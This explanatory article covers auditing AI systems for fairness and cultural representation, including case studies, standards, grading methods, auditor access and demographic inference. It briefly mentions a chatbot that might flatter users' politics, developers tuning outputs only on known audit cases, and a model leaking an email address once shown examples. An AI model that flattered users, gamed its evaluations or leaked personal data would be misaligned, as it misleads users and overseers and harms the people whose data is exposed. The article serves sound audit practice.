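# Auditing AI systems for fairness and cultural representation

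## What an AI audit is and why accuracy is not enough

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria, ending in documented findings. In a fairness audit, the auditor checks whether the system treats some groups of people worse than others, for instance by wrongly rejecting more of their job applications. In an audit of cultural representation, the auditor checks how the system depicts a culture's people, practices, knowledge and values. People carry out such audits because good average performance can hide serious failures for one group.

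AI auditing borrows from older fields such as finance and aerospace. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which proposes how companies might audit their own products, starts from a standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The standard defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, standards and plans. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an audit must have a named target, ideally one linked to a system in real use, and must serve accountability, so that somebody may have to answer for the result. A paper that tests a fairness formula on a toy model the researchers trained themselves does not qualify, however careful it is. The study found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that met its criteria.

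### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Auditors use benchmarks constantly, but a score becomes a finding only if someone has decided which score, for which people, counts as a failure. An AI product can pass every engineering check and still fall short of the ethical standards its maker has declared. Raji and colleagues compare this to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings.

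An impact assessment is a documented forecast of whom a system may affect and how, and organisations usually write it before deployment. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, assessors analyse the risks in context, consult the people concerned, judge the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to reduce the harm. Even a forecast made in good faith can be wrong, so an impact assessment cannot replace an audit, which supplies evidence about the system itself.

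Certification is a formal statement that a system or an organisation meets a standard. It may be based on an audit, but a certificate gives the reader only the result, without the evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems conform and attach a CE mark before selling them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, expect most developers to certify themselves, because the Act requires assessment by an outside "notified body" only for certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones.

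### Who audits, and for whom

In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or uses the system examines it, while in an external audit an outside body does. Definitions differ on hired firms. Birhane and colleagues call a consultancy under contract to the company an internal auditor, whereas Verma and colleagues count audit firms as external. Birhane and colleagues' stricter usage has merit, because a firm has reasons to be lenient when it audits its own client.

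Internal auditors can see training data, unfinished models and design decisions, and they can act before launch, but their reports seldom become public. External auditors often see only the system's outputs and often start after the harm has begun, but they can publish their findings. They include academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and they serve very different groups. Birhane and colleagues contrast Luminos.Law, a firm that markets its work for corporate clients as "privileged and confidential", with Foxglove, a non-profit that acts for people such as content moderators and gig workers. Foxglove's work contributed to the reversal of a British algorithm for grading school-leaving exams.

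### The four outcomes of a decision

An auditor can count different things in different kinds of system. A decision system scores, ranks or selects people, such as job or welfare applicants. A generative system produces text, images, sound or video. An auditor can often compare a decision system's output with the facts and sort the results into the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

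Suppose a welfare office uses a system to flag claims for fraud investigation, and investigators later determine which of the 1,000 claimants committed fraud. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True positive: fraudulent claim, flag | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| False positive: honest claim, flag | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| False negative: fraudulent claim, no flag | 20 | 5 | 25 |
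| True negative: honest claim, no flag | 820 | 75 | 895 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, counting both true positives and true negatives. Here it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. It is about 96% for group A and 80% for group B, but group B is too small to lower the total much. The total therefore doesn't reveal that the system wrongly flags one in six honest people in group B (15 of 90), compared with one in 42 in group A (20 of 840).

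Breaking accuracy down by group would not be enough either, because two groups could each have 90% accuracy while all the errors in one were false accusations and all the errors in the other were missed frauds. Most fairness measures that auditors use for decision systems are ratios of counts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts each type of error and correct decision separately. These counts are harder to obtain in practice than the example implies, because an office that investigates only the claims its system flags learns very little about the frauds it misses.

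### A fault of performance: *Gender Shades*

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. For their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), they first examined the test sets then available. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so a product could have misjudged every one of them and lost less than five percentage points of accuracy.

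The researchers therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for women's share of seats, and their populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The products labelled faces only as "male" or "female", so the researchers used the same two labels. The table gives each product's overall accuracy, then the share of each group it misclassified.

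| Product | Overall accuracy | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Error rates differ by 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points between women and men, and by 11.8 to 19.2 between people with darker and lighter skin. Both comparisons understate the problem because the errors are concentrated among darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the portraits but at least 61% of each product's errors. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin colour alone cannot explain the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of presenting as a woman, but the companies had not disclosed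 that data.

To check whether sharper European portraits explained the results, the researchers reran the analysis on South Africa alone, where picture quality was high and consistent and skin types varied. Error rates for darker-skinned women stayed between 23.8% and 36.0%, and Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women. That subset had only 91 lighter-skinned people, so its zero error rates for the other groups deserve some caution, but the high rates for darker-skinned women do not depend on them. After publication, IBM released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms, and Microsoft also reported upgrades, according to Verma and colleagues.

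### A fault of the target: the health-cost algorithm

A product can also predict accurately and still do harm if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product using records from a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

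The software did not use race as an input. Even so, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

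The cause was that the developers had trained the software to predict the following year's medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this to barriers such as transport and working hours, and to distrust or bias in dealings with doctors. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the product.

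Obermeyer and colleagues tested the explanation by training new models on the same hospital's data to predict different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions still identified high-cost patients reasonably well. Human review had not corrected the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, hardly more than the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

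The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result, which suggests that the first hospital was not unusual. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. This trial used Optum's data, so it does not establish what later changed in hospitals. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported that New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. Optum had reproduced the researchers' numbers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

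The two faults need different remedies. Better training photographs can help a face classifier that makes too many mistakes about one group. More data of the same sort would only have made the health software better at predicting spending, without removing the bias. An auditor therefore has to examine both what a system predicts and how accurately it does so.

### Allocative and representational harm

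Losing a place in a care programme is an allocative harm, a harm from the unequal distribution of jobs, money, services or penalties. Representational harm comes from the way a system portrays a group, including stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and can occur even if nobody loses a job. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on both kinds, without using these names: advertisements for highly paid jobs reached women less often (allocative), and image searches for "CEO" returned fewer women (representational).

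To assess allocative harm, an auditor needs records of who got what and some evidence of who should have got it. A confusion matrix organises this information. It is of little use for search results or generated images, because a single image of a male chief executive is not an error. The pattern shows only across many outputs, and the auditor has to choose a baseline for comparison, such as the actual share of women among chief executives or an equal split. Judging whether a portrayal demeans a group also requires people who know that group from the inside, because counting alone will not settle it.

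Some cases involve both kinds of harm. Software that classifies a darker-skinned woman as a man misdescribes her, and she may also lose a service if another system uses that result. An audit that collected only one kind of evidence would miss one of these harms.

### What makes a system auditable

Auditability is the degree to which a system's records, access and documentation allow an auditor to reach a supported finding. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. An auditor can test a model that nobody fully understands if the records, access and documentation are sufficient.

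By their account, an organisation must document how it designed, tested and used the system, keep a traceable record of where the data came from and how staff processed and labelled it, and log the system's operation. It must also give auditors access to this material and to information about the model itself. The EU AI Act legally requires much of this for high-risk systems, with duties on data governance, technical documentation and logging. Developers often regard such paperwork as optional and slow, and Verma and colleagues see the resulting gaps as a main obstacle to auditing. Systems that keep learning from their users are also hard to audit, because the version an auditor tested may no longer be the one in use.

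How much an organisation discloses also limits what an auditor can conclude. Buolamwini and Gebru could submit photographs and see the results, which let them prove a disparity but only guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores, prediction target and patients' later health, so they could trace the bias to a single design decision. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch government's student-finance agency, DUO, used a simple risk profile based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to choose which students' grants to check. DUO gave outside auditors the data and documentation, and they found indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

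## Turning principles into criteria that can be tested

Records and access let an auditor examine a system, but the auditor also needs criteria to check it against. Organisations usually start from a principle, such as a promise that their system will be fair, which is too general to test. An audit criterion is a requirement precise enough to test, specifying what the auditor measures, on whom, how, and what result counts as a failure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal by staff of the audit firm BABL AI, adds the condition that the auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit.

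### From "fair" to a pass or a fail

Suppose a bank uses software to decide which applicants for branch jobs to interview, and has promised that the software is fair. The auditor first names the harm and the people exposed to it. Here the harm is allocative, since people lose interviews. The auditor might look at women, older applicants, and older women in particular, because *Gender Shades* showed that errors can be concentrated among people who belong to two groups at once.

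The next step is to define "fair". It could mean that the software selects similar shares of each group, or that equally qualified applicants have the same chance regardless of group. If one group has more relevant experience on average, software can satisfy one definition and fail the other. The bank has to choose a definition and explain why. Suppose it chooses similar shares.

The auditor can then pick a measure. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the software selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. BABL AI's proposal requires a company to justify which outcome it counts as a selection, because interviews and job offers can give different ratios. The company must also list the settings that users can change and show which of them affect the outcome. For example, a recruiter who raises the cut-off score may change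 the ratio even if the code stays the same.

The threshold comes next. The bank could take 0.8 from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as a sign of adverse impact, or it could choose something stricter. Either way it should fix the number before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to put the line wherever the software passes. Finally, the criterion has to state what evidence the bank must supply. The finished version might read:

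> For applications received in the past 12 months, with the software at its default settings, every group defined by sex and age (under 50, or 50 and over) must have an interview rate at least 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The bank must supply the application records, explain how it obtained applicants' sex and age, and report the size of each group and the margin of error of each ratio.

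People may still disagree with the bank's idea of fairness, but they can now see what it is.

### When a measure misses its concept

A precise criterion can still test the wrong thing. The developers of the health-cost algorithm, for example, used spending as a proxy for medical need. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many of the harms described in the fairness literature to mismatches of this kind. They distinguish a construct, such as need or risk, which cannot be observed directly, from the observable data used to measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures.

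One of their examples is COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates US defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. This definition misses offenders whom the police never catch and includes people arrested by mistake. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will also be arrested more often for the same behaviour. As with the health-cost software, an auditor who checks the scores against arrest records may well find them accurate, even though those records are a flawed measure of reoffending.

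Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of gender stereotyping in search rankings, rephrases them as plain questions that an auditor can ask about any measure. The last column applies these questions to arrests.

| Part of validity | Question | Arrests as a measure of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, at first sight |
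| Content | Does it cover the whole concept? | No, it misses offences that lead to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the concept? | An auditor could compare it with surveys in which people report their own offences |
| Discriminant | Does it also track something else? | Probably the intensity of policing |
| Predictive | Does it relate to other outcomes as expected? | An auditor could check it against later convictions |
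| Hypothesis | Can researchers use it to test ideas about the concept? | Not safely, if they compare areas with different policing |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Courts may treat people from heavily policed areas more harshly |

Reliability, unlike validity, concerns how stable scores are over time, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to judge other models' output. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, two clerks who read the same file will count the same arrests, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

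Measurement errors are unavoidable, and they do the most damage to a fairness audit when they differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on the heights people report on dating websites. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so relying on those figures would overstate the height difference between them.

Fairness is a construct, and people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are disputes over values, and that people should have them openly rather than hide them in mathematics that those affected can't easily follow. On this view, the bank's choice between similar selection rates across groups and equal chances for equally qualified people is a decision about values, not a technical detail to leave to the auditor.

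### What the main standards and checklists require

An organisation seldom has to write its criteria from scratch. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) report in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist, but object that almost all of them only name the risks. Their own taxonomy, which the audit company Eticas maintains, reached version 3.0.0 in July 2026.

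The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published in 2020 by an expert group that the European Commission set up, has seven requirements, one of which is non-discrimination and fairness. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) still uses a checklist based on those requirements to train engineers and reviewers, but only to help them notice and classify problems. The trainees use a separate portfolio of measures to decide how to address the problems. ALTAI is a good place to start an audit, but it doesn't set a minimum acceptable impact ratio.

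The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide developed over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. It lists the management of harmful bias as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and divides an organisation's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Version 1.0 (NIST, 2023) is being replaced. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", in which SI stands for super intelligence. An audit report that cites the framework should therefore give the version.

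ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and organisations can obtain certification for meeting it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that an organisation can meet it by having suitable policies and a procedure for impact assessment, however its model performs in tests. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on carrying out such an assessment. IEEE 7003-2024 deals specifically with bias in algorithms, and an assessor can check whether an organisation conforms to it, but it too mainly describes a process.

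*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) covers measurement in more detail. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned the checklist, though it does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. The checklist recommends starting with the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates, and names several other fairness measures. It sets no pass marks, so an inspector checks whether the organisation has set its own threshold for deviant results.

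BABL AI's proposal, the "criterion audit", comes closest to a full set of testable requirements. The firm wrote its 14 criteria, with more detailed sub-criteria, for New York City's law on hiring software. Eight cover the analysis of group outcomes, three cover who in the company is accountable, and three cover the company's assessment of risks. The company usually runs the analysis, and the auditor checks the evidence. The criteria include details that a general checklist leaves out, such as which statistical test to use for samples under 30. But an impact ratio below 0.8 requires the company to justify the group's disadvantage and the auditor to decide whether to accept the justification, so the audit doesn't fail automatically.

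The table compares the texts on the four matters that concern an audit of fairness and cultural representation.

| Text and version | Group outcomes | Portrayal | Culture | Stakeholder input | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | One general fairness requirement | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Questions about participation | Names of risks |
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023), draft successor December 2026 | Harmful bias as a general characteristic | No separate characteristic | No separate characteristic | Recommended, with no set minimum | Names of risks and a process |
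| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) and 42005 (2025) | Left to the impact assessment | Left to the impact assessment | Left to the impact assessment | Information for interested parties | A process |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | A process for addressing bias | No set test | No set test | Identification of the people affected | A process |
| European Data Protection Board checklist (January 2023) | Named fairness measures | Mention of stereotyping, no measure | None | Questions about consulting the people affected | Measures without pass marks |
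| Criterion audit (2024) | Impact ratios by sex, ethnicity and their combinations, with a justification below 0.8 | None | None | Risks assessed from several stakeholders' perspectives | A test of the company's evidence |
| Eticas taxonomy 3.0.0 (July 2026) | An entry on worse outcomes for protected groups | A heading for stereotyping, demeaning portrayals and erasure | No category of its own | Community consultation for representational harm | A test method, with most thresholds withheld |

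All seven rows address group outcomes in some way, but none has a published pass mark for how a system portrays a group or culture. A company could follow several of these texts faithfully without examining any generated images.

### From a test result to a grade

Eticas has the most explicit procedure for turning a measurement into a verdict. The auditor begins with a probe, a procedure that provokes the behaviour under test. Each observation from a probe is a check. For a numerical check, a metric converts the raw output into a number, such as the share of trials in which something went wrong. The auditor then converts that number into a severity from 0 to 5, using bands that Eticas fixed beforehand. The highest severity among a risk's checks sets the grade for that risk, from A to E. A flag records whether the bad results are isolated, focal or systemic. The auditor then combines the grades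 of related risks into a category grade, starting from the worst and adjusting for how widespread the concerns are.

Eticas publishes its thresholds for only one example, which concerns privacy rather than fairness. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used existing results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, on how often GPT-4-0314, a 2023 OpenAI model, revealed an email address placed in its input. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when it had no example of such a leak to imitate, 51% after one example and 84% after three. These rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E. The flag is "systemic" because two of the three checks reached severity 3 or higher.

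The average leak rate was 45%, but the model leaked nothing to a lazy attacker and leaked as soon as someone made a small effort. The severity bands also depend on how the leak occurs. Severity 5 begins at a rate of 60% when a model reveals something a user typed in, but at 30% when it reproduces personal data from its training, because the people concerned don't know they are exposed.

The bank's criterion can take the same form. The bands and results here are invented. An impact ratio of 0.90 or more has severity 1 (grade A), 0.80 to 0.89 has severity 2 (B), 0.65 to 0.79 has severity 3 (C), 0.50 to 0.64 has severity 4 (D), and anything lower has severity 5 (E). The bank had 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and 200 in each group were aged 50 or over.

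| Check | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Severity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women against men, default settings | 18.4% and 20.0% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Women against men, stricter cut-off score | 6.8% and 8.0% | 0.85 | 2 |
| Women of 50 and over against the most selected group, default settings | 12.0% and 20.0% | 0.60 | 4 |

The grade is D. The software would have received an A on the first check alone. If the auditor had averaged the severities, the result would have been about 2.3, close to a B, and would have hidden the treatment of older women.

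When an auditor grades a system by its worst result, testing more groups or smaller ones makes it more likely that one will score badly by chance. A company could also protect its grade by agreeing to fewer probes. The criterion therefore needs a fixed list of probes and a rule for small groups. Under BABL AI's criteria, for example, a company may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample if it justifies the omission and discloses the group's size and selection rate.

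Eticas's grading procedure is worth copying, but its fairness grades are hard to check. The company sells audits, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose, and treats most of its thresholds as proprietary. Its public entry on unequal outcomes defines the risk and describes four forms of it: disadvantage where protected characteristics overlap, barriers for disabled people, worse service for some groups, and uneven allocation of opportunities. The entry doesn't give the thresholds for each grade. Eticas has also run the procedure on fairness data from DecodingTrust, but an outsider who sees a C for fairness can't tell whether the company graded strictly or leniently. Even the privacy thresholds it has published are a first attempt that it expects to revise.

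### Where ready-made measures are scarce

Auditors who write their own criteria can draw on a large research literature, though it covers some harms more than others. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers, found in a search that ended in February 2024, and classifies each measure by the main harm it signals. Of these, 198 are for allocative harm, 104 are for representational harm, and 53 are for systems that work less well for some groups. The rest concern matters such as privacy, trust and energy use.

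An auditor of a hiring tool therefore has almost twice as many measures to choose from as an auditor of an image generator. The real gap is probably wider, because some of the 104 measures count who receives errors or benefits, much as the allocative measures do. The reviewers classified them by how the original papers framed them. None of the 104 examines how users interact with a system's output.

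Culture has even less coverage. A few measures come close, such as one for how well a language model can adopt the views of a particular demographic group when prompted to. But none of the 205 measures that the reviewers linked to societal harm addressed cultural harm.

These counts cover research published by early 2024, so they miss later work on generative systems. They also don't show how common or serious each harm is, or how good the measures are. An auditor short of time may test what already has a formula, and so favour selection and error rates even for a product whose main risk is how it depicts people.

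A criterion also needs a rule for interpreting what is measured. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit rule of this kind in only 213 cases, or 26.9%, and few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the stated criteria concerned parity between groups. Systems rarely achieve exact parity, so practitioners use rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The reviewers also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model, to a harm that users later suffered.

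### Common criteria or criteria fitted to context

One response would be for all auditors to use the same criteria. If they use different ones, buyers can't compare products, regulators can't compare reports, and companies can choose the auditor with the easiest test. Accountants call this last practice opinion shopping, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that little prevents it in AI auditing. BABL AI, the auditing firm behind the paper, has a commercial interest in making auditing an established profession, but the warning also casts doubt on such firms, since it implies that strict auditors may lose clients to lenient ones.

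The case against uniform criteria is that the same number can mean different things in different places. Rismani and colleagues note that a sensible threshold depends on the application, the people who use it and how much risk is tolerable. Prégent and Grinbaum similarly say that a surveillance camera calls for different remedies in a prison, an airport and a school. They also acknowledge the common criticism that people who tick every box on a checklist come to believe they have met the requirement. Uniform criteria are even harder to defend for portrayals, because an image that is harmless in one community may be insulting in another.

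Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of a criterion. Definitions, formulas and the minimum evidence can be the same everywhere. A bank's circumstances don't justify defining selection rate in its own way or omitting how it obtained its applicants' ages. The groups to examine and the threshold often need to vary. Eticas organises its method roughly this way, with general rules and tests for each type of system, adjustments for some sectors, and a final layer for the individual audit.

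Flexible thresholds also make it easier for a company to excuse itself. The criterion audit limits this by requiring written justifications, but that works only if the auditor is competent and independent enough to reject a bad one. BABL AI's staff concede that auditors have few training resources and learn such judgement mostly on the job. A stronger safeguard would be for the company to publish its threshold and reasons before testing begins. People who might lose a job or a benefit could then object to the threshold while there was still time to change it. Where the law sets a minimum, the threshold could be stricter but not looser.

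## Securing access, demographic data and an independent auditor

A criterion like the bank's is of little use to an auditor who can't see the application records or tell which applicants are women. The company under audit holds the records, privacy law limits how anyone may use data about people's backgrounds, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### What each level of access can show

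*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and examine the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Records of real cases also fall under outside-the-box access, but a fairness auditor should treat them separately because they show what happened to actual people.

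| Access | Findings it can support | Findings it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A disparity on the auditor's own test cases | The cause, or the size of the disparity among real applicants |
| Inputs and logs | Selection rates among real people, and error rates where someone has checked the truth | The design decision behind a disparity |
| Model internals | Whether the model encodes a characteristic such as sex | Whether the developers chose a sensible target, or what staff do with the output |
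| Documents and staff | Which data or design decision probably caused a disparity | How the finished system behaves |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It lets an auditor query an AI system repeatedly and observe its behavior without a theory of how it works. This access was enough for *Gender Shades*. But Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases alone. A black-box audit can prove that a disparity exists but not that there is none, because the auditor may have tried the wrong cases.

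Logs record how a system treated real people, but often not whether it treated them correctly. For *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues had DUO's data on 298,882 students with grants, but DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of them. The researchers therefore compared how often the risk profile labelled different groups high-risk, not how often it was wrong about them.

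Access to a model's internals can provide evidence that no set of test cases can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than many sample conversations. An auditor could search a hiring model for traces of applicants' sex in the same way. But the methods are still imperfect, and a model may encode sex without using it to rank applicants.

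Documents and staff are most useful for explaining a disparity. The fault in the health-cost algorithm was its prediction target, which an auditor could have learned from one page of documentation. Casper and colleagues add that auditors can use such material to decide where to look. If an unrepresentative group supplied the training data, for instance, the auditor can test for the biases that group is likely to have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs each level of model access with a matching amount of information. Fairness auditors would benefit from the same rule, since they can't learn from weights alone why a company chose to predict spending.

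Outsiders get only the access that developers choose to give them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to the leading companies' systems is often black-box only, though a few bodies, such as the British and US government testing institutes, get deeper access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), some companies, including the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, partly publish their models. The same paper also notes that outsiders often observe behaviour in real use that never appears in a company's controlled tests, so even an internal team with full access has reason to listen to them.

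Companies have some legitimate reasons for caution about giving auditors access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality and the fear of compromising security by sharing too much when nobody has defined what an auditor needs. According to Casper and colleagues, a developer can address such concerns by hosting auditors on its own premises, or by giving them a mock version of the model and data on which to write tests, which the developer then runs on the real system. Amsterdam has run outsiders' tests on its own data in a similar way. Casper and colleagues want auditors always to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems means much less when the auditor saw only outputs.

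### Finding out who belongs to which group

Even with full access to a company's records, an auditor may not know the applicants' ethnicity or religion. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) lists three usual reasons why this data is missing: the organisation never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. Missing demographic data also weakens New York's mandatory hiring audits.

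Asking people directly is usually the best way to collect data on identities such as ethnicity. The main source of error is people who don't answer. If applicants who expect discrimination skip the question more often, the audit loses many of the people who matter most to it. Tomar hid some of the group labels in US census survey data to test whether an audit would still recommend the same method for reducing bias. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sample. This is only partly reassuring, because Tomar used the full labels to measure the results, which an auditor with missing labels cannot do.

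Linked records can supply missing demographic data without a questionnaire. Early estimates of bias in DUO's checks relied on surnames, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied data on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients, as group totals without names. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives the results for 2014. The profile labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. They were 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. Even among students with a high-risk label, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background for a check, so staff selection contributed to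 the disparity as well as the software.

Linked data has its own limits. The statistics office rounded counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten, which can hide small groups that share several characteristics. It defined origin by where students and their parents were born, so students whose grandparents had migrated counted as Dutch, regardless of how others saw them. The data also could not show whether one group misused grants more often. DUO had checked that group more and so caught more misuse in it, and its random sample was too small to correct for this.

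### Inferring race from names and addresses

US law generally bars lenders from recording an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, while also forbidding them to discriminate by race. Regulators have therefore inferred race from other data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It multiplies two figures from the census, then scales the results so that they add up to 100% across all groups:

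P(race, given surname and area) ∝ P(race, given surname) × P(area, given race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all White Americans. The odds that a resident with this surname is Black are then three to one, a probability of 75%. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is false wherever relatives live close together. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) adds that the census undercounts minorities and lists only surnames with at least 100 bearers, so the estimates are less accurate for some groups than for others.

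A method for inferring group membership can be right about most people and still distort an audit badly. In a hypothetical example, software selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The auditor's method labels 90% of each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to who was selected.

| Group | People | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True group A | 900 | 360 | 40.0% |
| True group B | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
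| Labelled A (810 from A, 10 from B) | 820 | 327 | 39.9% |
| Labelled B (90 from A, 90 from B) | 180 | 63 | 35.0% |

Because group A is much larger, its few mislabelled members make up half of everyone labelled B. This shrinks the measured gap from 10 percentage points to 4.9 and raises the measured impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.88, so software that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

Real data can show even larger distortions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) used North Carolina's voter file, in which people report their own race. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG estimate was 24.1. The paper's own correction raised the estimate to 48.5. That correction assumes that surnames make no further difference among people of the same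 race in the same place, so it would be a poor choice for auditing an employer suspected of rejecting people because of their names.

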